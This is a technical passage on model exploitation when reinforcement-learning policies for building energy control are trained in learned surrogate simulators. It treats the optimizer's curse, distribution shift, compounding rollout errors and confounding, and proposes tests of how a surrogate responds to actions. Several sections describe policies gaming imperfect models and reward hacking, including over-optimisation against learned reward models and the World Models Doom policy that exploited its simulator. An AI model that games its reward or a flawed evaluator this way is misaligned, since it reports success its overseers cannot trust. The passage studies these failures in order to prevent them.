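A surrogate can predict its test data well and still produce a useless policy, as XGBoost did in the simulated electricity grid. With J(π) for a policy's return on the plant and Ĵ(π) for its return in the surrogate, the exploitation gap is

gap(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)

Suppose the surrogate predicts that a policy will cost €40 a day in energy and discomfort, but on the plant it costs €90. The predicted return Ĵ is −40 and the real return J is −90, so the surrogate overestimates the return by €50 a day. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, also treat model exploitation as an overestimate of the return, and look for conditions that keep it below a limit C. Training raises Ĵ without access to J, so the overestimate can grow over thousands of updates without showing in the training curve.

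Three processes increase the effect of the surrogate's errors. Optimisation selects actions that the errors make look better than they are. The policy also moves into conditions that the recorded data barely cover. Finally, the surrogate takes its own predictions as inputs, so its errors can accumulate.

### Choosing the luckiest prediction

Suppose 50 cooling settings would all use the same amount of energy. The surrogate predicts the consumption of each with an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5% of consumption. For any one setting, the surrogate is right on average. But an optimiser picks the setting with the lowest prediction, and because true consumption is the same for all 50, that is the setting with the most negative error.

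According to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), the largest and smallest of 50 standard normal draws lie 4.498 standard deviations apart on average. The distribution is symmetric, so the smallest lies on average half that distance, 2.249 standard deviations, below the mean. On average, the surrogate will therefore predict a saving of 2.249 × 5% = 11.2% when the true saving is zero.

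Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for business decisions. A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) shows that it needs neither normal nor independent errors. Let S be the true saving of a setting and Ŝ the predicted one, let c be the setting that the optimiser chooses and b the one that is truly best. Then

Ŝ_c − S_c ≥ Ŝ_b − S_b

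because the chosen setting has at least as high a prediction as any other, and the best setting has at least as high a true saving. Which setting is truly best doesn't depend on the errors, so the right-hand side averages zero if the predictions are unbiased. The left-hand side, the overestimate for the chosen setting, therefore averages zero or more.

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of settings. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the expected maximum of n standard normal draws as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. With errors of 5% this gives:

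| Equally good settings compared | Expected false saving |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 7.7% |
| 50 | 11.2% |
| 1,000 | 16.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.3% |

Halving the surrogate's error halves the false saving, but reducing the number of settings from 50 to 25 only lowers it from 11.2% to 9.8%.

Real settings are not equally good, which reduces the effect. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the original paper, give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If the options are equal, the expected overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. It falls to 0.54 at a spacing of one standard deviation (the original paper incorrectly gave 0.22), 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. If the true consumption of three settings differs by 5% from one to the next, and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 5%, the search picks the best setting 73% of the time,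 but the expected false saving is still 2.7%.

Correlated errors also give the policy less to exploit. A network usually makes similar errors for setpoints of 24.0 and 24.1 °C, so 50 closely spaced setpoints may provide only a handful of independent errors to choose from. An error that is the same for every setting doesn't affect the choice, but it distorts the reported saving if the predicted consumption is compared with metered consumption, as in Zou, Yu and Ergan's study of air handling units.

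The errors don't cancel over a year of decisions. If a policy picks the lowest of 50 fresh predictions every 15 minutes, each pick has the same expected bias. Over 35,000 steps the random variation averages out but the bias remains, so the predicted annual total is very close to 11% too low. A neural-network policy can't choose quite so freely because it gives similar actions in similar states, which limits how closely it can follow the surrogate's errors.

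High average accuracy gives little protection against exploitation. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a surrogate with an R² arbitrarily close to 1 can still pick the worst candidate of all. R² averages over every candidate, but the search uses only the top-ranked one, so a few large errors are enough to mislead it. If a surrogate badly underestimates consumption for one setting in a hundred, an engineer who checks 50 settings at random has a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong. A search through 50 random settings has a 40% chance of including a bad one, and if the error is large enough, the search will choose a bad setting whenever one is included.

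Ma and Zhao also tested surrogates on design problems for which they knew every true answer, such as choosing a neural network's architecture. The rank correlation between a surrogate's R² and the loss from following its choices fell as low as 0.33. These problems involved one-off choices rather than control over time, but a policy search relies on a surrogate's top-ranked options in the same way.

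### Moving to where the records are thin

The example of 50 settings assumed that every prediction was equally uncertain. A surrogate's errors are usually larger where it had little data, so the search is more likely to pick unfamiliar settings. Suppose 25 of the equally good settings are common in the records and have errors of 2%, while the other 25 are rare and have errors of 10%. The expected false saving is 3.9% for the best-looking common setting and 19.6% for the best-looking rare one, so the search will almost always pick a rare one.

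*WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents optimise aircraft wings, reports that its surrogate's error variance is largest away from the training designs, which is where optimisation moves the designs. A design also scores better if the surrogate fails to predict that it will break down, because the score then includes no penalty. Similarly, a building surrogate that fails to predict overheating scores the policies that cause it too highly.

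*Distribution shift* is the difference between the states and actions in the records and those that the new policy produces. Because of it, a surrogate that tested well can predict badly under the new policy, even if the surrogate itself hasn't changed. Suppose the surrogate's error is 2% in common conditions, which make up 99% of the records, and 40% in rare conditions, which make up the other 1%. Its average error on test data from the same controller is 2.4%. If a new policy spends half its time in the rare conditions, the surrogate's average error rises to 21%.

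The shift begins with actions and spreads to states. In the office whose operators never set more than 25 °C in a heatwave, a policy might set 27 °C on a hot afternoon. At first only the action is outside the recorded data. An hour or two later the simulated room may be at 26.5 °C, which also never happened in a heatwave, and the surrogate must then extrapolate even for an ordinary setpoint. Because these departures can accumulate, a policy that differs only slightly from the old controller at each step can end up far from that data.

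If the surrogate overestimates the cost of an unfamiliar setting, the policy stops using it, and the error no longer affects the predicted return. If the surrogate underestimates the cost, the policy uses the setting more. Most errors along the trained policy's path therefore make its return look better than it is. On a real plant, a higher bill than predicted would soon correct the mistake, but training in the surrogate provides no such correction. Overestimating costs also does harm, because the policy may pass over settings that would save energy, and the exploitation gap doesn't include that loss.

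*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) includes an example of a maze in which a route that respects the walls takes seven steps to reach the goal, while a simulated route through a wall takes three. If the learned model allows both, an algorithm that rewards speed will prefer the route through the wall. Bhamidipaty and colleagues argue that exploitation is concentrated where training data are sparse. In their maze experiments, each network learned from 500 recorded moves and predicted 84 to 88% of all moves correctly, so a policy might find shortcuts among the 12 to 16% predicted wrongly.

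The relevant error is therefore the surrogate's error in the region the policy uses. Frauenknecht and colleagues give a limit C that depends on the length of the rollout and on the surrogate's worst error within that region, not its average error over the records.

### Feeding predictions back in

A simple formula shows how errors build up along a rollout. Let eₜ be the error in the simulated room temperature at step t, and b the new error that the surrogate adds at every step. Roughly,

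eₜ₊₁ = L · eₜ + b

where L is the share of an existing error that carries over to the next step. For a room with a time constant of 20 hours and steps of 15 minutes, L is about 0.988. It is slightly below 1 because a room that is too cool takes in a little more heat from outside.

Suppose the surrogate predicts a slightly too low room temperature at each step, with b = −0.02 °C. A one-step test would hardly reveal this error, because the temperature normally changes by about 0.15 °C per step. After a day of 96 steps, however, the simulated room is 1.1 °C too cool. A policy can then leave the cooling off while the surrogate predicts a comfortable room, but on the plant the same decision would leave people too warm.

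If b instead varied at random around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02 °C, most of the errors would cancel, and the typical error after a day would be only 0.12 °C. Policy training can undo that cancellation by favouring sequences of actions for which the errors are consistently in the direction that raises the simulated reward. Errors that look random in the records can therefore act like a constant bias along the policy's path. A test rollout that replays recorded actions will not show this effect.

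A network that extrapolates may also have an L above 1, although no ordinary room does. With L = 1.05, the same error of 0.02 °C per step would grow to 43 °C within a day. An engineer would notice that at once, but a drift of one degree looks like normal operation and is enough to change which policy seems cheapest.

The form of the surrogate's memory determines how long an error lasts. The LSTM described earlier reads a window of 12 rows, so after three simulated hours the window contains no measured room temperatures. Other LSTMs carry their memory cell through the whole rollout. If a wrong prediction adds a false amount to the cell and the forget gate stays at 0.99, 38% of that amount remains a day later. A surrogate might therefore carry a false estimate of the heat stored in the walls, with no sensor readings to correct it during the rollout, whereas on the plant each new measurement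 would at least correct the inputs.

Errors don't always lead to exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual returns for a policy that swings up a two-jointed pendulum, and finds small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. According to the paper, this is probably because the controller predicts only a short way ahead and plans again from a new measurement at every step. The result is encouraging for model predictive control, but it comes from a single simulated task, and the paper notes that its models may be less accurate on others. A policy trained entirely on day-long rollouts has neither safeguard during training.

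### When the surrogate ranks policies wrongly

The exploitation gap measures how wrong a prediction is. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) instead defines exploitation by how models rank policies. Take a fixed reward function and a set of policies. Two transition models T and T′, such as the plant and a surrogate, are *exploitable* if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

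In other words, the two models rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose the surrogate predicts that holding the office at 27 °C costs €40 a day and holding it at 25 °C costs €60, while on the plant they cost €90 and €62. Training in the surrogate would choose 27 °C, the worse policy. If the surrogate had instead halved the true cost of every policy, its predicted costs would be far too low, but it would rank the policies correctly and training could still find the best one.

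The main theorem applies to policy sets that contain an *open subset*, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy that can be reached from it by small enough changes to the action probabilities in any state. Neural-network policies with adjustable action probabilities typically come close to meeting this condition, whereas a list of five fixed schedules does not. When this condition holds, any two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same return.

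The proof compares the directions in which small changes to a policy raise its return in each of the two models. If these directions differ at some policy, a small change there improves the return in one model and worsens it in the other, and the policies before and after that change form the reversed pair. If the directions agree at every policy in the open subset, the smooth mathematical form of the return forces the two rankings to agree everywhere. The same result holds when the set contains only nearly optimal policies, so restricting training to good policies doesn't remove the problem. It also holds when the set contains only policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state.

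The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title, however, because it doesn't establish how large a reversal is or whether training will find it. A surrogate counts as exploitable even if it ranks 24.1 °C above 24.0 °C when 24.0 °C would save only €1 a year in the real plant. For this reason the paper also defines ε-exploitation, which counts a reversal only if the two policies' returns differ by more than ε in both models, and derives a planning horizon within which no such reversal can occur.

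The paper measures two examples with three states, two actions and a largest possible return of 10. In one, the largest reversal was 0.66, and in the other it was 4.35. The pair of models with the smaller reversal differed more in their predicted probabilities, so a larger prediction error need not do more harm to the ranking. (The paper calls this quantity the "exploitation gap", which is different from the predicted return minus the delivered one.)

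The proofs also assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the policy observes the full state. In a real building, temperatures and fan speeds are continuous, and sensors measure only part of the state. The result applies to a simplified building with temperatures rounded to the nearest tenth of a degree, but strictly speaking not to an LSTM surrogate with a continuous memory. Continuous states are unlikely to make the problem disappear, but the paper does not prove this.

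There is no general answer for a finite list of policies. A surrogate may rank five candidate schedules correctly, but the theorem neither rules this out nor guarantees it, so someone still has to check the ranking against the plant.

### Reward hacking and model exploitation

*Reward hacking* is the corresponding problem with a wrong reward. The environment behaves correctly, but the formula or network that scores the policy gives some policy a higher score than another that is better under the true reward. In a learned energy simulator, a network's error leads to reward hacking if the network only estimates the energy term in the reward, and to model exploitation if it predicts the next state. A network that predicts both temperatures and power, like the one Zhang and colleagues built for a data centre, can cause both problems.

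*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking. Suppose policy π scores higher than π′ in the plant but lower in the surrogate. Each policy visits each state-action pair in the plant some number of times, counted with less weight on later visits. Let the new reward for each pair be the count for π′ minus the count for π. In the plant, π′ then scores higher than π under the new reward but lower under the true one, which is reward hacking.

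Errors in the next-state model can't reproduce every case of reward hacking. Suppose a controller chooses one fixed fan speed, and its reward depends only on the power drawn at that speed. An error in the power curve can reverse the ranking of two speeds, but an error in the predicted temperature can't, because temperature affects neither the reward nor the choice of speed. In such a system, an engineer could work only on making the power curve more accurate.

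Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate the two kinds of error in a bound on the size of the gap:

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε_r / (1−γ) + γ L_r (1+L_π) ε_s / [(1−γ)(1 − γ L_s (1+L_π))]

Here ε_r is the largest error in any step's reward, and ε_s is the largest error in any next state. L_r, L_s and L_π limit how strongly the reward, the next state and the policy's action respond to small changes in their inputs. With a reward-only network, ε_s is zero, so the second term vanishes. In that case, at γ = 0.99, a reward error of at most €0.05 per step can shift the return by at most €5. With a next-state network, the second term adds the effect of errors that carry over from one step to the next.

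The bound's structure is more useful than its numerical values. It held in all of Timor and colleagues' 525 test cases, but was typically 29 times too large on one benchmark and 286 times too large on the other. It also requires γ L_s (1+L_π) to be below 1. Nearly all of a temperature error in a room persists to the next step, so L_s is close to 1, and at γ = 0.99 the condition holds only if the policy responds weakly to temperature. A building that heats and cools slowly may therefore have no guarantee of this kind over a long horizon.

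Timor and colleagues also prove that zero-mean random noise in the reward leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged. The noise makes the updates more variable, but using more rollouts reduces this variability. More rollouts don't remove a systematic bias. A trained neural network's error is systematic, even if it looks random across the test data, because the same state and action give the same error every time, so training longer in the same surrogate can't average it away.

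Researchers have measured this effect with learned reward models, mostly outside energy control. As a policy trains against such a model, its predicted score can keep rising after its true score has started to fall, which is called *over-optimisation*. Timor and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the gap between the learned score and a "gold" score, a stand-in for the true score, grew with further optimisation. Ma and Zhao point to a similar result for repeated sampling, where picking the best of many attempts with an imperfect checker eventually stops helping and then does harm. An energy policy might similarly learn to avoid cooling empty rooms, which saves energy, and later find a fan speed at which the surrogate underestimates power use. The predicted saving would rise through both stages, so an engineer couldn't use the training curve to decide when to stop.

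### The game that a recurrent network imagined

In the best-known demonstration of model exploitation, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018, *World Models*) trained a policy inside a recurrent network that had learned to imitate a scene from the video game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from the other side of a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

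The training data came from 10,000 games played at random. One network compressed each picture into 64 numbers, and a recurrent network learned to predict the probabilities of the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The policy had only 1,088 adjustable weights. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varied these weights and kept the versions that survived longest in the recurrent network's simulation, without using the real game.

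In early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the policy moved in a way that made it vanish. These movements don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute such failures mainly to distribution shift, since the policy reaches states far from those in the recorded random games. They also point out that the policy received the recurrent network's internal memory as an input. This gave it information about how the simulator worked that no player of the real game has, and made it easier to find movements that manipulated the memory.

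Their remedy was to make the imitation less predictable. A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the network draws the next picture from its predicted probabilities. At a low temperature it nearly always produces the likeliest outcome, much like an ordinary LSTM surrogate that returns a single prediction. The table gives the average scores with their standard deviations, and the exploitation gap calculated from the averages:

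| Temperature | Score in the imitation | Score in the real game | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policies scored nearly perfectly in the imitation but slightly below random play's 210 in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the imitation was harder than the game, and the policy did better in the game than in training. At 1.30, the imitation was so hard that the policy learned less.

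At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the policy did, because a fireball was never the most likely next event. The policy was therefore not quite exploiting the simulator in the way the experiment is famous for. Nearly every policy would have scored almost perfectly, so the scores gave little information for training. An energy surrogate that returns only the most likely outcome could fail in the same way if it never predicted rare events such as a chiller fault or a sudden crowd in a meeting room.

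Added randomness helped in this game, but Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best temperature only because they had the real game to test on. Scores in the imitation were highest at 0.10, so an engineer who had only the surrogate would have picked the policy that did worst in the real game.

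## Testing how the surrogate responds to actions

An engineer can catch some of these failures before training a policy by changing an action in the surrogate and checking that the predicted temperature and energy use change roughly as they would in the plant. Comparing predictions with held-out records doesn't test this, because the old controller chose the actions in those records. A low error shows only that the surrogate predicts well while that controller is running. Coraci, Brandi and Capozzoli (2023), in *Effective pre-training of a deep reinforcement learning agent*, warn that such a model may stop working once a different kind of controller takes over.

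This problem is called *objective mismatch*. The model is trained to be accurate, but the project needs one that leads to a good policy. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and found that one-step prediction accuracy did not always correlate with good control. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed later research in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and report that the two are often uncorrelated. The mismatch can also work in a project's favour. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More* that a policy may never expose an inaccurate model's errors.

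### Guo and colleagues' fan controller

*Investigations on the Influence of Model Accuracy in Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much worse a policy performs when it is trained in an imperfect surrogate. The controlled system was a detailed physics simulation of a single heavy-walled room, 6 by 8 metres, in Chicago's climate. Every 15 minutes, the policy chose one of 50 speeds for a fan that blew in air at 14 °C. The reward was minus the sum of 100 times the energy cost in dollars, the squared temperature violation, and 10 times the squared change in fan speed.

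They fitted three surrogates for the room temperature:

- a thermal circuit with three heat resistances and two heat capacities, fitted to one week of data
- LightGBM, a tree-based model similar to XGBoost
- an ordinary neural network, which the paper does not describe as recurrent

The tree model and the network had only four inputs: outdoor temperature, sunshine, hour of the day and airflow. They received no past room temperatures. All three surrogates used the same formula for electricity use, which was accurate to about 1.5%, so the differences between them come from the temperature predictions.

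The first version of the tree model, trained on one month of data, had a typical error of only 0.94 °C on a test day, but it underestimated the temperature when the fan ran slowly. The policy therefore learned to turn the fan down, which kept the predicted temperature below the upper limit while the virtual building became very hot. The fan had run at random speeds during that test day, so even a test with varied actions can miss that a model is inaccurate for some of them if it averages the error over all of them.

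Guo and colleagues then gave the tree model and the network three months of data and compared all three surrogates with the virtual building over a test week. In one test, the fan speed varied at random, and in the other, it rose repeatedly from 0 to 100%.

| Surrogate | Mean error, random speeds (°C) | Largest error, random speeds (°C) | Mean error, rising speeds (°C) | Largest error, rising speeds (°C) |
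|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal circuit | 2.18 | 5.66 | 2.36 | 5.72 |
| Tree model | 1.56 | 14.69 | 1.59 | 16.29 |
| Neural network | 2.61 | 25.35 | 2.56 | 23.61 |

The tree model had the lowest mean error, but its largest error was almost three times the thermal circuit's. The tree model and the network were least accurate at low fan speeds, possibly in part because they had no information about the heat stored in the walls. The table is therefore weak evidence about LSTMs, which receive past temperatures.

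For each surrogate, Guo and colleagues trained policies with six random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the random choices during training. They also trained an "ideal" policy in the virtual building itself. The table shows rewards (closer to zero is better) for one week in the virtual building. The "final episode" column shows the best seed's reward.

| Controller | Final episode | Best reward | Average reward |
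|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | −747 | −747 | −747 |
| Ideal policy | −564 | −526 | −557 |
| Trained in thermal circuit | −692 | −638 | −754 |
| Trained in tree model | −640 | −582 | −1,747 |
| Trained in neural network | −662 | −638 | −1,378 |

Of the three surrogates, the tree model produced the best single result but the worst average, which was more than twice as bad as the rule-based controller. The thermal circuit's average was about the same as the controller's, and no surrogate beat the controller on average. The averages come from tests during training, so some of the low scores may be due to policies that had not finished training.

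The paper reports improvements over the rule-based controller of 7.4% for the thermal circuit, 14.4% for the tree model, 11.4% for the network and 29.5% for the ideal policy. The first three figures are from the final episode, but the 29.5% is based on the ideal policy's best reward. The ideal policy's final-episode improvement was 24.5%, so policies lose less performance from the use of surrogates than the published comparison suggests.

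However, Guo and colleagues picked the best seed by testing the policies in the virtual building. They also reported the tree model's policy after 200 episodes instead of 300, because beyond 200 its reward fluctuated in the virtual building while staying stable in the surrogate. A real project has no such test building and would have to try all six policies on the occupants to find the best one, so the average across seeds is a better estimate of what one training run would achieve.

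The tree model's reported policy cut the week's energy cost from $7.16 to $5.63 but also raised discomfort from 2.0 to 12.3 degree-hours. The ideal policy reached 12.0 degree-hours, so most of this increase comes from the reward's weights, not the surrogate's errors.

### How feedback control hides the effect of cooling

The tree model failed even though it was trained on deliberately varied fan speeds. Ordinary records can also suffer from *confounding*, in which something that influenced the old controller's action also influenced the outcome.

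Suppose half of all afternoon hours are sunny, and the surrogate has no sunshine sensor. Without cooling, the room warms by 1.0 °C in a sunny hour and stays at the same temperature in a cloudy one. In either case, cooling leaves the room 0.6 °C cooler than it would otherwise be. The old controller reacts to the warming room, so it cools in 90% of sunny hours and 10% of cloudy ones.

| | Change in a sunny hour | Change in a cloudy hour | Average in the records |
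|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling on | +0.4 °C | −0.6 °C | +0.3 °C |
| Cooling off | +1.0 °C | 0.0 °C | +0.1 °C |

Because 90% of the hours with cooling were sunny, the room warmed by an average of 0.3 °C while cooling ran and 0.1 °C while it was off. A model fitted to these records would predict that cooling warms the room by 0.2 °C. If the controller had instead cooled in 80% of sunny hours and 20% of cloudy ones, both averages would be +0.2 °C, and cooling would appear to have no effect. More years of the same records would give the same averages.

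The model has learned what usually happens when cooling is on, E[ΔT | a], where ΔT is the temperature change and a the action. A policy needs to know what would happen if it switched the cooling on, E[ΔT | do(a)]. If the records include the confounder z, here the sunshine, the second quantity follows from

E[ΔT | do(a)] = Σ_z p(z) · E[ΔT | z, a]

This gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.1 °C for cooling on and +0.5 °C for cooling off. The difference is the correct effect, −0.6 °C. The formula works only if the records contain both actions in both kinds of weather. If the controller always cooled in the sun, the records would have no sunny hours without cooling to compare.

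Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) argue in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* that any information the old policy used and the model lacks acts as a confounder. In their example, an agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns nothing. The agent mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies, so a model that doesn't include the type of bear predicts a reward near 1 for going into the forest and hugging, when hugging whichever bear appears earns 0.25 on average. A planner using this model would choose the forest over staying at home for a reward of 0.6, even though an agent that looks before hugging can expect only 0.5 in the forest.

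In buildings, operators who turn up the cooling before a crowded meeting create the same problem, because the logs seldom record how many people came. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) shows that under certain conditions *proxy variables*, which carry information about a hidden influence, can correct the estimated rewards. Carbon dioxide readings might serve as a proxy for occupancy. Planned excitation prevents the problem during data collection, so no later correction is needed.

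### Accurate networks that barely respond

Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks*, fitted an LSTM to three years of records from a three-room apartment in Dübendorf. Over more than 750 rollouts of up to three days, its average error was 1.27 °C, compared with 1.79 °C for a linear model based on heat flows. They then compared the LSTM's predictions when one room was heated, cooled or neither, with no heating or cooling in the other rooms. The three predictions were almost indistinguishable, and sometimes the LSTM predicted a cooler apartment with heating than with cooling.

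Their explanation is that weather and time of day were enough to predict the temperature. Glass covers the apartment's whole east side, so the sun strongly affects the temperature, and every controller used during those years had kept the rooms comfortable by reacting to the weather in similar ways. The LSTM had probably learned how the apartment behaves together with its controller. A long rollout on recorded actions could not reveal this, because the controller had also influenced the test data.

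Training a surrogate on more data can make its response to actions worse. In *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025) predicted the temperature of a student office in Syracuse, New York, up to 24 hours ahead. An LSTM had an average error of 0.38 °C, slightly better than the 0.41 °C of a network with built-in physical constraints. But when they varied the thermal power from 4 kW of heating to 4 kW of cooling, the LSTM's predicted temperature stayed the same. They also measured *temperature response violation*, the sum of all predicted changes in the wrong direction. The LSTM's violations grew as the training data increased from 7 to 300 days. They suggest that more varied weather made the effect of the heating and cooling harder to isolate.

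In *ThermoForce*, Wang (2026) tested the effect of actions directly, using pairs of EnergyPlus simulations that differed only in the thermostat schedule. In Chicago's heating season, a thermal-circuit model fitted to ordinary records had the lowest forecast error of the methods compared, 0.76 °C, but its error in predicting the effect of a schedule change was 1.36 °C, nearly twice that of Wang's own method. In Phoenix's cooling season, the same kind of model predicted the direction of the effect correctly in only 1% of steps.

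The paper's abstract combines these results to describe a model with the best accuracy and the wrong sign. But in Phoenix the thermal circuit had the largest forecast error of the methods compared, so Chicago is the clearer demonstration. The Phoenix model's error in the predicted effect was 0.64 °C, the same as that of a forecaster that ignores the action, so its predicted effects were probably close to zero rather than large and in the wrong direction. That fits Wang's warning that feedback control can drive the fitted effect of an action to about zero.

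### A test procedure

The first test applies a step change to one action. It starts from a few hundred moments in the held-out records, covering different seasons, times of day and loads. From each moment, the surrogate runs twice with the same weather and starting state, but the second run changes the action by a fixed amount. The difference between the two predictions is the predicted effect of that change.

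The room's heat-balance equation gives the effect to expect. If extra cooling power q runs continuously for a time t, the temperature should change by about

ΔT(t) = −q · R · (1 − e^(−t/RC))

Suppose R is 10 °C per kilowatt and C is 2 kWh per degree, so the time constant is 20 hours. One extra kilowatt of cooling should then lower the temperature by about 0.5 °C after an hour and 7 °C after a day. The air in a real room responds faster at first because the walls lag, so an engineer might accept any prediction within a factor of two of these values. A surrogate that predicts a drop of 0.02 °C after an hour fails, even though the sign is right.

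Jiang and colleagues' measure would miss that failure because it counts only changes in the wrong direction, so a surrogate that did not respond at all would have no violations. They describe the measure as a minimal requirement and show an LSTM that passed it even though its response was unrealistic.

Predicted energy use needs the same check. If a chiller delivers 3 kWh of cooling per kilowatt-hour of electricity, an extra kilowatt-hour of cooling should add about 0.33 kWh to the predicted consumption. If the surrogate adds only 0.1 kWh, it predicts less than a third of the electricity that the extra cooling requires, and the policy will use too much cooling.

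The effect should also fade after the action returns to normal. *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021), an earlier study of the same approach, tests this by comparing predictions with and without heating. The predictions separate as soon as the heating starts. Once it stops, the gap slowly closes because the warmer room loses more heat. A gap that keeps growing means the surrogate would also amplify its own errors in a rollout.

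#### Sweeping each action through its range

In the second test, the engineer raises one action from its lowest to its highest permitted value in small steps, including values the old controller avoided. They look for flat stretches, jumps and reversals in the surrogate's response that have no physical cause.

Some reversals in an action's effect are real. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes work by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane on two commercial cooling plants. Running two chillers used more energy than running one at a load of about 700 kW, but less at about 2,800 kW. The response that a test expects from the surrogate therefore has to depend on the load.

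Luo and colleagues had no simulator. Their networks predicted future energy use and possible constraint violations directly from the current readings and a proposed action. The early networks had a low prediction error but often ignored the actions, because the old controller had kept many settings constant. The team drew up a few dozen relationships from engineering knowledge and past data, and built tests that changed one action at a recorded moment. They combined the results into one score:

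score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / typical size of the change

This score became the main criterion for deploying a new model. To improve it, they cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and accepted a higher prediction error in some cases. They also trained only on data from their own exploring controller, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much.

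The resulting controller saved about 9% and 13% of energy in two three-month live trials. The team had no time to run versions without the tests, so the trials could not show how much the tests contributed. The expected changes also came partly from historical data, so they can contain the same confounding as the model unless the engineer compares hours with similar loads and weather.

#### Long rollouts with changed actions

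The third test is to run the surrogate for at least as long as the rollouts planned for policy training and plot its error against time. With recorded actions, this test reveals drift but not a failure to respond to actions, as the Dübendorf apartment example shows. A second copy of the network, trained without the action columns, is a useful control. If it predicts the records just as well, the first copy's accuracy on those records is no evidence that it has learned what the actions do.

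Better evidence comes from actions chosen independently of the conditions, such as a few days of planned excitation kept out of the training data.

Because their building was simulated, Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues could start the surrogate and the building from the same state. The surrogate's one-day error rose roughly tenfold on new actions, from 0.08 to 0.90 °C by one measure and from 0.19 to 1.66 °C by another. (The paper appears to swap the labels for root-mean-square and mean absolute error, since it reports the first as smaller than the second, which is impossible.) The policies still worked well, probably helped by the weekly refitting, which a project that trains once from old records would not have.

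#### Reporting the worst errors by region

An average over all tests can hide large errors in one region, which can be enough to ruin the policy. The engineer should group the results by action and operating conditions, such as fan speed and outdoor temperature, and report the number of test points, the mean error and the worst error for each combination. Errors tend to cluster where data are sparse, so a combination with no test points should be reported as untested.

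The direction of the error also matters. In summer, predicting too low a temperature tends to make the policy cool too little, while predicting too high a temperature mainly wastes energy. Reporting the largest underestimate at each fan speed would have revealed the problem with Guo and colleagues' tree model, which was not visible in the average error of 0.94 °C.

The results of these tests apply only to the trained network that was tested. Jiang and colleagues found that some LSTMs responded correctly after several attempts, and that the response kept fluctuating during training even after the prediction error had settled. An engineer therefore has to repeat the tests on the version used to train the policy, and again after every refit.

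### Building the right response into the model

If a surrogate keeps failing, penalizing wrong responses during training may not help. Di Natale and colleagues added a heavy penalty whenever more heating lowered the predicted temperature. The penalty made the predicted effects smaller, but just as many had the wrong sign.

Changing the model's structure worked better. They split the predicted temperature into two parts, T = D + E. A neural network computes D from sunshine and time, without access to the heating or cooling power. A simple heat balance updates E:

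Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ + a·uₖ − b·(Tₖ − Tₒ) − heat lost to neighbouring rooms

Here u is the heating power, negative for cooling, and Tₒ is the outdoor temperature. Training can change a and b but keeps them positive. More heating therefore always raises the predicted temperature, as long as b and the losses to other rooms are small enough for each time step. The full model uses separate values of a for heating and cooling. Three versions had average errors of 1.17 to 1.25 °C, slightly below the unconstrained LSTM's 1.27 °C. In the office Jiang and colleagues studied, hard constraints removed all violations but usually reduced accuracy slightly.

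Wang also separates the two effects when fitting the model. The method first uses hours with the equipment off to learn how the room behaves without heating or cooling. It then holds the fitted values fixed and estimates the effect of heating or cooling from the remaining hours. This requires idle hours in suitable conditions. If the equipment is off only at night, for example, those hours don't show how sunshine affects the room. For a more direct estimate, Wang uses one to three days of paired runs with different actions but the same weather and occupancy. Such runs are easy to produce in a simulator, but a single real building can't repeat the same conditions exactly.

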